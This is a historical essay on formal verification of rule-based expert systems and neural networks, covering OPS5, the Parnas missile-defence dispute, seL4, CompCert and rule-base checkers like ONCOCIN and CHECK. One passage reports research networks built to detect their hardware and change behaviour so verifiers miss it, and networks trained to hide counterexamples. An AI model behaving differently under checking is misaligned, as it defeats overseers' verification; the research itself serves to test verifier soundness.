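# Formal verification of rule-based and machine-learning systems against safety specifications, from the 1980s to the present

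## Rule-based systems, safety specifications and proof

Formal verification means proving, by mathematics or by exhaustive symbolic search, that a system as modelled satisfies a written specification. The idea is almost as old as the electronic computer. In 1949 Alan Turing proved in a short paper that a program for factorials always stops and always produces the right number. He proved a lemma about each instruction, then combined the lemmas. Albarghouthi (2021) observes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that proofs about programs still work in much the same way. Turing had also described a primitive ancestor of today's neural networks in 1948, but until recently almost nobody worked on both neural networks and verification.

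Verifying artificial intelligence became a practical concern in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that do specialised tasks normally thought to need human expertise. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, mention ONCOCIN, which helped physicians choose chemotherapy treatments, and add that worries over legal liability had held up medical diagnosis systems. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems*, called the lack of well-defined checking methods a major obstacle to wider use. NASA's Langley Research Center, which was interested in cockpit systems, commissioned a study from the computer scientist John Rushby of SRI International. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) considered programs, not yet built, that would diagnose faults in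 flight or advise on fuel and thrust. They would only give advice, but Rushby repeated a piece of folklore that people either ignore such a program or rely on it completely, in which case the pilot merely carries out its decisions.

### How a rule program runs

Most of these expert systems were knowledge-based systems, which stored knowledge about their subject explicitly, usually as if-then rules, separately from the program that reasoned with it. In Rushby's example, a conventional program has one procedure for converting Fahrenheit to Celsius and another for converting back, while a knowledge-based system could store the single equation C = (F − 32) × 5/9, which a general reasoning program could use in either direction.

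OPS5, a language for writing such rules, shows the machinery well. A program in OPS5 consists entirely of production rules, if-then rules whose conditions the computer matches against stored facts and whose actions add or remove facts. The facts held at a given moment make up the working memory. Here is a toy cockpit adviser with three rules:

- Diagnosis rule: if engine 1 is running and its oil pressure is low, add the fact "engine 1 suspect".
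- Shutdown rule: if engine 1 is suspect, add the fact "advise shutting down engine 1".
- Thrust rule: if engine 1 is suspect and engine 2 has failed, add the fact "advise reducing thrust on engine 1" and remove "engine 1 suspect".

Suppose the instruments put three facts into working memory: engine 1 is running, its oil pressure is low, and engine 2 has failed. The inference engine, the program that selects and applies the rules, compares every rule with these facts. Only the diagnosis rule matches, so it fires and adds "engine 1 suspect" to working memory. The inference engine then compares the rules with the facts again. Now the shutdown rule and the thrust rule both match, and the inference engine has to pick one, a step called conflict resolution. After the chosen rule fires, the cycle repeats until no rule is left to fire. Forgy (1981), in *OPS5 User's Manual*, calls this loop the recognize-act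 cycle.

OPS5 resolves conflicts by a fixed list of preferences. Its simpler strategy, LEX, drops any match that has already fired, then prefers matches that use the most recent facts, then rules with more conditions to test, and chooses arbitrarily among any that are still tied. In the example, both rules use the newest fact, "engine 1 suspect". After that, the thrust rule's match has another fact to compare and the shutdown rule's has none, so LEX prefers the thrust rule. It fires, the pilot gets sensible advice, and the shutdown rule no longer matches because "engine 1 suspect" is gone.

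The same rules can produce a much worse result with a different inference engine. The *CLIPS User's Guide* lists seven conflict-resolution strategies for CLIPS, a later rule language, including random choice. Under random choice, the shutdown rule may fire first, and the program then advises a pilot with one working engine to switch that engine off. The thrust rule fires on the next cycle, so the pilot receives both pieces of advice.

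A neural network is a chain of arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on numbers adjusted during training, rather than on rules an engineer can read. The smallest example Albarghouthi gives takes a number x, computes 2x + 1, and passes the result through a ReLU, the function max(0, x), which turns negative values into zero. Real networks have thousands or billions of such numbers in place of the 2 and the 1. An engineer can find and delete the shutdown rule in a rule-based system, but usually no single weight in a network corresponds to that rule. An ordinary feed-forward network is simpler in one respect, because it has no loops and so always finishes after a fixed number of steps, whereas a rule program can keep firing forever.

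### Why expert systems were hard to trust

Rushby traced the unreliability of knowledge-based systems to four sources. One was that developers worked by trial and error, adding a rule whenever they found a case the existing rules missed, often without a written objective for judging when they had finished. Another was that the knowledge base had to be extracted by hand from human experts. Rushby cited psychological evidence that people often cannot report accurately how they reach conclusions, so even a conscientious interviewer could end up with rules that contradicted one another or left gaps.

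Nondeterminism was another source of difficulty, as in the toy adviser example. When several rules apply, the inference engine must choose between them, and its choice can depend on trivial differences in the input or on irrelevant facts elsewhere in the store. Very similar inputs may then give wildly different outputs.

The last was unsound inference engines, which draw conclusions that do not follow. Rushby's example is Prolog, a programming language based on logic. For speed, Prolog systems of the time left out the occurs check, a test that stops the program from equating a variable with an expression that contains that variable. Given that every number is less than its successor, a Prolog system without the check can conclude that some number is less than itself.

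Some researchers did not think the technology was the main reason rule-based systems were hard to verify. Culbert and colleagues argued that with properly documented requirements, a rule-based system might be easier to check than conventional code. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, attributed most of the difficulty to the complexity of the tasks and the way the systems were developed. That seems right about trial and error and badly elicited knowledge, since a more disciplined process can reduce both. It is less convincing about conflict resolution and unsound inference, which come with the tools however good the documentation is. Developers were also under little pressure to be disciplined. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes on a vicious circle in which customers did not ask for checks because nobody knew how to do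 them, so nobody learned. Agreed methods of certification were also missing.

### Verification, validation and testing

Papers of the period constantly refer to "V&V", or verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need, which a written specification may fail to capture. O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat the usual slogans for the two, "building the system right" and "building the right system". Lydiard complained that writers often used the words interchangeably. The distinction matters because a proof can show only that a system meets its specification. If low oil pressure on engine 1 actually calls for something other than reduced thrust, the toy adviser is wrong even if it has been proved to follow its specification. O'Keefe and O'Leary make the general point that an expert system is both a piece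 of software and a model of somebody's knowledge, so the software can be free of bugs while the model is mistaken.

Testing is the more familiar way to look for errors, and it can serve both purposes, but its coverage is limited. A program with 40 yes-or-no readings has about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, and at a thousand runs a second, trying them all would take about 35 years. For ordinary engineering products, people avoid testing every case by assuming that similar cases behave alike. Rushby's point that similar inputs can produce different outputs undermines that assumption. Testing in practice was far from exhaustive. Rushby reports that the formal evaluation of MYCIN, a medical expert system, used 10 test cases, and that of R1, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, used 50. He thought such tests were designed to show that a system could perform like an expert, not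 to find out how often it performed badly.

A proof covers all the cases at once, including those that nobody thought to try. But it covers them only on certain conditions.

### What a proof needs

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. The output is yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. The method of inference must also be sound, since otherwise a yes does not guarantee that the property holds.

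The property to be verified is the specification. For most AI tasks a complete specification is out of reach; as Albarghouthi remarks, nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. But people can often write a partial one, and the most useful kind here is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. For the toy adviser, one safety property is that the program never advises shutting down engine 1 when engine 2 has failed. (Rushby's "minimum competency requirements", which set precise limits on how badly a system may perform, are a similar idea.) A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that whenever oil pressure is low the program eventually gives some advice. A finite run can refute a safety property, because the bad thing occurs at a particular moment, but no finite stretch of a program that is still running can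 refute a liveness property, since the advice might always come on the next cycle. Engineers often get round this by adding a deadline, because "advice within ten cycles" is a safety property. Safety alone is also very easy to achieve, since a program that never gives any advice satisfies the shutdown property.

That property has a short proof for the three rules as OPS5 runs them. Working memory initially contains only instrument readings, including engine 2's failure. Only the shutdown rule can add the forbidden advice, and it matches only while "engine 1 suspect" is in working memory. Whenever that fact is present, the thrust rule also matches. OPS5 fires the thrust rule first, which removes the fact, so the shutdown rule never fires.

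The argument depends heavily on the model of the system. It uses OPS5's order of preference and fails if the choice is random, so a rule language needs a formal semantics, an exact definition of what its programs do. It also assumes that there are only three rules, although some versions of OPS5 let a running program write new ones. Neural networks have a similar problem. Most verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds at every step, and the rounding depends on the precision and order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this gap with networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Because these networks were designed to deceive, the result does not show that ordinary networks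 go wrong in this way, only that the proofs do not rule it out. One remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that even the most successful existing tools for this left a large majority of its benchmark problems unsolved.

A proof also depends on its assumptions about the environment. The toy proof assumes that engine 2's failure is in working memory before the program starts. If a slow sensor reports the failure a few cycles late, the shutdown rule will already have fired, and the pilot will have received the fatal advice even though the proof contains no error. Engineers can usually state what the surroundings of a chip or a device driver may do. Seshia and colleagues contrast this with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables.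 Allowing for every conceivable behaviour of the other drivers helps little, because the verifier then reports many accidents that could never occur.

Finally, the inference may be carried out by hand or by a computer program. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, finds either a proof or a genuine counterexample for every question in its class. A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, if a network copies an input between 0 and 1 into two units and subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each unit does not record that the two are equal, so it can conclude only that the output lies between −1 and 1. This conclusion is true, and the verifier is sound, but it is incomplete because it cannot prove that the output stays below 0.5, even though it does. An incomplete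 verifier raises false alarms or fails to return an answer. Unsoundness is far worse for safety because it leads to false assurances.

Verifiers have bugs, and a false proof is hard to detect when nobody knows the right answer. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore planted 206 known counterexamples in 26 networks, which were trained to hide them from the usual search methods. The annual competition for neural network verifiers adopted a benchmark of this kind in 2025. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every property in the benchmark is false, so any verifier that reports a proof probably has a bug.

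### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s, Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem that can seem to rule out formal verification: no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

A checker that could determine whether any given program will ever output "shut down" could also determine whether any given program stops. For any program p, one can write a new program that runs p with its output hidden and then prints "shut down". The new program prints those words exactly when p stops. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine whether every given program stops, so no such checker can exist.

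The theorem rules out a single method that answers correctly for all programs. People can still prove things about a particular program, as Turing did with his factorial program. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites a much larger example, seL4, a complete operating-system kernel whose developers checked it mathematically against a formal specification. People can also build a sound verifier for arbitrary programs, provided that the verifier may sometimes fail to reach an answer.

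The theorem does not apply to finite systems. If a system has a limited number of states, a computer can in principle visit each one and check whether it violates the specification. Forgy's manual describes both bounded and unbounded versions of OPS5. Working memory could grow arbitrarily large in the versions written in Lisp, but another version limited it to 1,023 elements. A feed-forward network built from ReLUs can also be checked in principle, even if its inputs are treated as exact real numbers, because each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. That leaves a finite number of combinations, and within each one the network performs only linear arithmetic. However, the number of combinations can double with every ReLU, and *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) notes that complete methods may in the worst case have to search them all.

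## The dispute over missile-defence software and what a proof can show

In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was soon nicknamed Star Wars. Computers would control the proposed system, which would detect a missile attack, work out where the missiles were heading, tell warheads from decoys and shoot the warheads down. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) cites an estimate that the system would need at least 10 million lines of code. Artificial intelligence was one of the techniques under consideration, and was the subject of an Air Force master's thesis, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative's Battle Management/Command* (Gozzo, 1985).

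On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from the panel advising on the missile-defence software. He argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software, in eight short essays published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). He did not oppose weapons research. The New York Times (1985) reported that he had helped develop the battle computer program for the Navy's A-7 aircraft and was still a consultant to the Navy.

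### Why Parnas expected the software to fail

Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. Engineers can describe an amplifier with continuous functions, which guarantee that similar inputs give similar outputs. A program has an enormous number of separate states and no such guarantee. Computer hardware also has many states, but manufacturers build it largely from copies of small circuits that they can test exhaustively. Software has little repetition of that kind.

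Programmers normally rely on trial and error. They release a program once new errors turn up slowly enough, and they go on repairing it in use. Parnas mentions debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. SDI software could not be developed this way, because nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a nuclear war, and the war would end too soon for repairs. The programmers would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys behaved, and the enemy could change that behaviour on the day of the attack. The attack might also destroy an unpredictable part of the computer network running the program.

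Parnas thought proof could not substitute for the missing tests. The proofs he had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. Long proofs often contain mistakes, especially when only their author reads them. The most practical proof techniques applied to programs that do one thing at a time, while SDI would have many processes running at once. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still get the right answer after a hardware failure, and its assumptions were extremely unrealistic. Above all, there was no specification to prove anything against. If somebody wrote one, it might be wrong or incomplete, and Parnas said he did not know what a proof of the SDI software would mean even if he had it.

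Others shared Parnas's doubts, including Lin (1985), who warned in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* that reliable software for such a system might be impossible. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. He wrote in a July 1985 note, *Computing for SDI*, that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had argued that people did not know enough to write down what this particular program should do, and his argument did not depend on any such law.

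His point about size has weakened since then. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has about 8,700 lines of C code. The work took roughly 20 person-years, including tool development. At that rate 10 million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, and the true figure would probably be higher because the parts of a large program interact. Better tools can reduce the work, but the specification would still be missing. As a partial solution, Rushby later proposed specifying and proving only the most critical properties. The United States never built the full system, so Parnas's prediction about it remains untested.

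### What Parnas meant by artificial intelligence

Some people hoped that AI would succeed where ordinary programming could not. Parnas replied that the term had two meanings. He used "AI-1" for the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence, and "AI-2" for the rule-based programming technique used in expert systems. A speech recogniser built on probability theory counts only as AI-1, and a rule-based program for a task with a known algorithm counts only as AI-2.

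Parnas admired some work in AI-1 but found no body of techniques specific to AI. Its best programs came from studying the problem closely, as good programs do elsewhere, and most of the results were specific to one problem. He considered AI-2 dangerous because it relied on unreliable rules from experts and on development by trial and error, two faults that Rushby also listed later. The usual result, he wrote, was a program whose behaviour was poorly understood and hard to predict, and "one never knows when the program will fail."

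R1, Digital's configuration program, was the standard success story for expert systems at the time. Parnas had read that it had become a maintenance nightmare, and he suspected that a conventional program would do the job better. An expert system also needs a human expert, and for SDI, Parnas doubted that anybody could look at objects in ballistic flight and reliably pick out the warheads.

His evidence was mostly personal. He had examined the claims of some AI-2 researchers and found that their programs handled a few obvious cases but failed in general. Still, people who wanted to use such systems took his criticism seriously. Rushby quotes it at the start of his report for NASA and concludes that people should not use such software in many situations where it would otherwise be valuable unless there is compelling evidence that it is trustworthy.

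A modern neural network does not fit neatly into Parnas's categories. Nobody builds it from rules extracted from an expert, so it is not AI-2, but his complaint that behaviour is hard to predict applies to it at least as well as to AI-2.

### Proofs that nobody reads

Parnas's remark about unread proofs echoes an earlier attack on the idea of program verification. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. Readers who find it convincing restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, and the theorem becomes more credible as it survives all this.

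A written proof is weaker evidence on its own than people outside mathematics suppose. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. De Millo and colleagues also describe an American and a Japanese group of topologists who proved contradictory results. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find the other's mistake. A third group eventually obtained a proof that supported the Americans.

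On this view, program proofs never receive such scrutiny because they are long, shallow and dull. De Millo and colleagues imagine a programmer who gives 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". Nobody will read the proof, so the programmer must take it on faith. Designers who share that faith might also leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have any.

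The paper's other main objection was that real software has long, peculiar specifications and keeps changing. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. A proof for one version of a program may not carry over to a version that differs by a single line.

One reply is that a computer can check the proof. McCarthy made this point in another 1985 note, *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs*, where he observed that being checkable by computer is intrinsic to the notion of proof. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, but checking it only means confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. De Millo and colleagues had already objected to this idea. They cited mathematical results that some simple statements have no proof of feasible length, and they predicted that a verifier would never accept a real-life program. But those results concern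 worst cases and don't establish how long proofs about useful programs are. seL4 is a counterexample to the prediction. Its proof ran to about 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and a program called Isabelle checked every step.

People still have to read the statement of the theorem and need some reason to trust the checker, but both take much less work than reading the proof. Isabelle passes every inference through a small core of code. Its users run the same code in all their other proofs, so they come to trust the checker in something like the communal way that De Millo and colleagues described.

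Their objection about change has held up better. When the seL4 developers added a feature that made up less than 5% of the code but affected many parts of the kernel, Klein and colleagues reported that repairing the proof took about 17% of the original proof effort. That is a lot of work, though far less than starting again.

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who worked on verification himself, had replied to the paper at the time in his *Letter to the Editor* (1979). He later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but framed the debate as a choice between sensible engineering without any verification and an unrealistic vision held only by the most naive enthusiasts, though he added that there were unfortunately quite a few of them.

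### Programs and the machines that run them

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance. He distinguished algorithms from programs. An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it by deduction alone. A program, in his sense, sits in the memory of a physical computer and causes things to happen, and only experience can show how a physical object behaves. He therefore held that a proof would guarantee nothing about what a machine will do, even if a computer had checked every step.

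Fetzer's main target was C.A.R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (Rapaport, 2012) quotes Hoare's claim that purely deductive reasoning from a program's text can in principle reveal "all the consequences of executing it". Taken literally, this is false, because the text contains no information about hardware faults such as a loose wire. Elsewhere, however, Hoare conceded most of Fetzer's point when he wrote that the reliability of the electronics would limit anyone's confidence in a verified system.

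In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other researchers (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that verification researchers did not claim to offer absolute guarantees about hardware, and that Fetzer had ignored existing work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

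Fetzer answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made the claims he attacked, and that a working compiler or chip is also physical. He distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract structures, from the inconclusive "relative" verification possible for physical systems.

Fetzer was right that the strong claims had been published. But his distinction still lets practitioners do most of what they need to do. They can prove that a program behaves properly if the machine works as described, then gather evidence that it does. Civil engineers likewise rely on calculations, although no calculation can guarantee that a steel beam has no hidden crack.

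Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, offers a much shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Every program, including one running on real hardware, satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. This refutes the broadest version of the claim but does little against the version about guarantees, because meeting such a specification guarantees nothing about how a program behaves.

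CompCert provides some evidence of how much Fetzer's gap matters in practice. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed it with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the code's meaning. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside conventional compilers. They used a tool to generate random C programs, compiled them with several compilers, and compared the results, since correct compilers should agree.

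Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, but CompCert's bugs lay outside what Leroy and colleagues had proved. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stages, which optimise the code, though they found many in those stages of the other compilers. After about six processor-years of testing, they could not make CompCert's latest development version produce wrong code.

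Random testing cannot show that no bugs remain, but it found many more bugs in the unverified compilers than in the verified code. This difference is good evidence that a proof about an abstract program can make a physical system much more reliable.

One of the CompCert bugs also illustrates Fetzer's point. Some instructions on PowerPC chips have room for only a 16-bit number. The proof contained no mistake, but it relied on a formal description of the chip that omitted this limit, so the compiler could generate an instruction with a number too large to fit. The assembler, which carries out the last step of translation, rejected the instruction.

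### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960 an American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who met to assess the alarm were sceptical because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at Xerox, told this story at a symposium on accidental nuclear war that opened on the day Parnas resigned. He said a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

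Before people write a program, they settle on a model of its subject, which sets out the things the program should deal with and which of their features matter. A program for giving drugs might take account of a patient's weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. The programmers then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, but not that the model fits the world. Smith therefore wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

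Smith gave the example of a program that must split a number C into two factors. Its specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a program that returns 1 and 14 provably meets the specification, though the programmer wanted 2 and 7. The programmer rules out 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. Smith still thought such proofs were useful, because trying to construct one often exposes careless thinking about the model, even when the finished proof would not have revealed the mistake.

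Defenders of verification can answer that a good proof states its assumptions, so other people can check them. This could have helped in the Thule case. To prove that the system would raise an alarm only when missiles were coming, the designers would have needed a premise connecting radar echoes with missiles, perhaps that nothing else produces echoes of this kind. An astronomer who read that premise might well have realised that the moon also produces them.

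But designers can avoid the premise by specifying only what happens inside the machine. Smith contrasts "raise this line level 3 volts" with what people want, which is a missile launched only if the attack is real. Proving the first requires no assumption about the moon, so it gives nobody a reason to consider the moon. Even a specification about the outside world includes only the assumptions somebody thought of.

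Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, shared Smith's concern about such failures but objected that engineers do not design every system from a model. This objection limits Smith's account of how people build software, but his criticism still applies to formal proofs, which always need a model of some kind.

Smith pointed out that people usually come to trust a program by using it for a long time in its real setting, but SDI could have no such trial. A simulation could not replace one, because programmers would base the simulation on a model too, and if they had forgotten the moon in the system's model, they would probably forget it in the simulation's.

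seL4 shows how far careful work can narrow the gap. The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, about 600 lines of low-level assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all behaved as expected. In 2013 Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from that list by showing, for one family of processors, that the compiled kernel matched the verified C code. The hardware stayed on it. A later proof that seL4 can keep one program's data secret from another left out leaks through timing, and in 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, attacks that use timing to extract secrets from ordinary processors.

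Careful defenders of verification accept that a proof never covers everything. Lawrence Paulson, the original author of Isabelle, was one of those who wrote to the journal against Fetzer in 1989. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) notes that proofs about secure systems typically assume that nobody can break the underlying encryption. He writes that every such assumption needs attention, though not necessarily through formal verification. *Computational Intention* cites Fetzer for the similar point that some "physical residue" is always left for people to check.

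How much a proof leaves unproven depends on the system's task. CompCert's specification relates a programming language to a processor's instructions, both of which people designed and documented. A specification for missile defence would have to describe Soviet decoys, and the Soviet Union would have had good reason to build decoys that didn't match the description. Proposals to prove general AI systems safe call for models of much more of the world.

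## Checking rule bases for contradictions and gaps

Parnas's main objection to proving the missile-defence software correct was that nobody could write its specification. Expert systems had the same problem on a smaller scale, since their developers often didn't write down what the program should do. But some faults can be found without a specification. If one rule gives a patient a full dose and another gives the same patient a reduced dose, at least one of them is wrong, whatever the right dose is. In the 1980s several groups wrote programs that searched rule bases for anomalies, which are patterns that suggest an error without proving one.

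Their forerunner was TEIRESIAS, which Randall Davis developed at Stanford in the 1970s. When MYCIN got a diagnosis wrong, a doctor could use TEIRESIAS to find and change the rules responsible. It also looked for patterns in the existing rules. In Rushby's example, a doctor adds a rule about two attributes of a patient but leaves out the patient's age, which every earlier rule about those attributes included. TEIRESIAS would suggest adding a clause about age. Such suggestions depended on the existing rules, so they were useful only once the rule base was nearly complete.

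### The ONCOCIN rule checker

ONCOCIN advised physicians at Stanford on patients in trials of experimental cancer treatments. The protocol for each trial set out the drugs, the timing of visits and the conditions for changing a dose. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe (1982), in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, described a program that checked ONCOCIN's rules while the team was still writing them. It needed no test patients and no working inference engine. Preece writes in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that most people in the field regard the program as the first verification tool for knowledge-based systems.

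An ONCOCIN rule concludes a value for one attribute, such as the dose of a drug, from the values of other attributes. It also names a context, usually the drug or combination of drugs to which it applies. The checker groups together all the rules that conclude the same attribute in the same context. For each group, it lists every attribute that appears in the rules' conditions and makes a table of all the combinations of their values. It then works out which rules apply to each combination and reports four kinds of anomaly:

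- Conflict: two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
- Redundancy: two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- Subsumption: two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so whenever it applies the other does too.
- Missing rule: no rule applies in some situation.

Suwa and colleagues print the table for the dose of cytoxan, a chemotherapy drug, when a physician gives it as part of a combination called CVP. The conditions involve three attributes with two relevant values each, which makes eight combinations:

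| Do blood counts allow a full dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle since radiation? | Rules that set the dose | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 80 | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | 67 and 667 | Redundancy |
| Yes | Yes | No | 76 | None |
| No | Yes | No | None | Missing rule |
| Yes | No | Yes | 82 | None |
| No | No | Yes | 69 and 600 | Conflict |
| Yes | No | No | 76 | None |
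| No | No | No | None | Missing rule |

Rule 76 is a default that covers every patient with good blood counts. ONCOCIN uses it only if no ordinary rule applies, so the checker does not count it as conflicting with rules 80 and 82.

ONCOCIN's rules 69 and 600 conflict. For a patient with poor blood counts, rule 600 gives the lower of the previous dose and 250 milligrams per square metre of body surface. Rule 69 also reduces the dose to account for the blood counts. ONCOCIN stops once a rule has supplied a dose, so the patient's treatment would depend on which of the two rules it tried first. For each missing rule, the checker could write the conditions in English and leave the dose blank for the expert to fill in.

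Suwa and colleagues considered conflict the only one of the three kinds of inconsistency that was certain to be an error. Redundant rules do no harm in ONCOCIN until someone corrects one copy and forgets the other. They are worse in a program like MYCIN, which adds up the evidence for each conclusion and would count the same evidence twice. A missing rule may describe a patient who cannot exist. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper, gives the examples of pregnant men and alcoholic infants. The checker therefore only displayed possible errors, and the expert decided which ones were real.

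The team ran the checker periodically as ONCOCIN grew. It identified missing rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicting and redundant rules, usually because somebody had given a rule the wrong context and so put it in the wrong table. It once proposed a rule for a meaningless combination of values, and while discussing it the team realised that several yes-or-no attributes were really alternative values of a single attribute. Both the doctors and the programmers found the tables easier to read than separate rules. Suwa and colleagues did not report how many errors the checker found or estimate how many it missed.

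The method works only if each table has few attributes, because each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of rows. ONCOCIN's contexts divided its rules into many small groups, but other rule bases do not divide so easily. In *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992) mention two of their own, with about 150 and 500 rules, in which more than 90% of the rules concluded values for the same attribute. Another had only 144 rules but used 49 attributes with three values each, so a complete table for it would have about 2.4 × 10²³ rows.

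### CHECK and EVA

At Lockheed, Nguyen and three colleagues extended the ONCOCIN checker's methods to rule bases written with the company's own expert-system software. They described the resulting program, CHECK, in *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985). CHECK compares every rule with every other rule, a total of 4,950 pairs for 100 rules. For each pair, it records how the two sets of conditions are related, how the two conclusions are related, and whether either conclusion appears among the other rule's conditions.

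CHECK uses the links between conclusions and conditions to find circular rules. For example, one rule might conclude that anybody with a degree is a graduate, and another that any graduate has a degree. Some inference engines would loop forever on these rules. Preece and colleagues point out that OPS5-like programs usually would not, because they do not fire a rule twice for the same match.

CHECK also looks for dead ends, which are rules with a condition that no user or other rule can satisfy, or a conclusion that nothing else uses. Preece and colleagues give the example of a rule that concludes that somebody is a "PROFESOR". The inference engine accepts the misspelling as a new word and fires the rule normally, but the rules about professors never match the result.

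In other ways CHECK was weaker than its predecessor. It reported a conflict only if two rules had exactly the same conditions, so it would miss the conflict between "if P and Q, then R" and "if Q, then not R". It also checked only for missing values of a single attribute, not for missing combinations. If rules set a price for small and large items, CHECK could detect that medium items had no price, but it could not have found the gaps in the cytoxan table.

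Lockheed's next tool was the Expert Systems Validation Associate, or EVA, which Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues intended to work with any expert-system software. It translated rules from several languages into logic and searched for errors with a theorem prover. Developers could also declare facts about the subject, for instance that nobody is both male and pregnant. EVA then searched for inputs that would lead the rules to both conclusions. Without such a declaration, a checker can detect that "male" contradicts "not male" but not that it contradicts "pregnant". EVA's more powerful checks therefore required people to write part of a specification, whereas CHECK and the ONCOCIN checker worked without one.

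Lockheed built a version called DEVA for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to check rules written in a commercial system called KEE. Lockheed's *Validation of Knowledge Based Systems* (1991) reports that none of the DARPA projects DEVA was meant for still used KEE rules by the time the developers were building it. The KEE users' group could not supply rules either, so the developers tested DEVA on in-house systems and on artificial rule bases of about 1,000 rules.

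Lockheed got one real rule base from NASA, written in CLIPS. Its 104 rules diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with thrusters that astronauts used to fly outside the space shuttle. DEVA found four redundant rules, nine "unreachable" predicates and many rules that could never fire. These results need some caution because, according to Preece, Lockheed's translation of languages like CLIPS kept the logical content of the rules but left out their procedural side. Lockheed later stopped developing EVA. Preece says one of the main reasons was that it was written in Prolog and was hard to move to other computers.

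### Contradictions that no pair of rules reveals

A rule base can contradict itself even if no two of its rules do. Rushby shows this with an example that includes these four rules:

- If P or Q, then A.
- If Q or R, then B.
- If A, then D.
- If B, then not D.

Suppose a user enters Q. The program concludes A and B, then D from A and "not D" from B. CHECK would report nothing, because the rules for D and "not D" have different conditions. Lydiard thought contradictions that emerge only through deduction were almost certainly much more common than direct contradictions between two rules.

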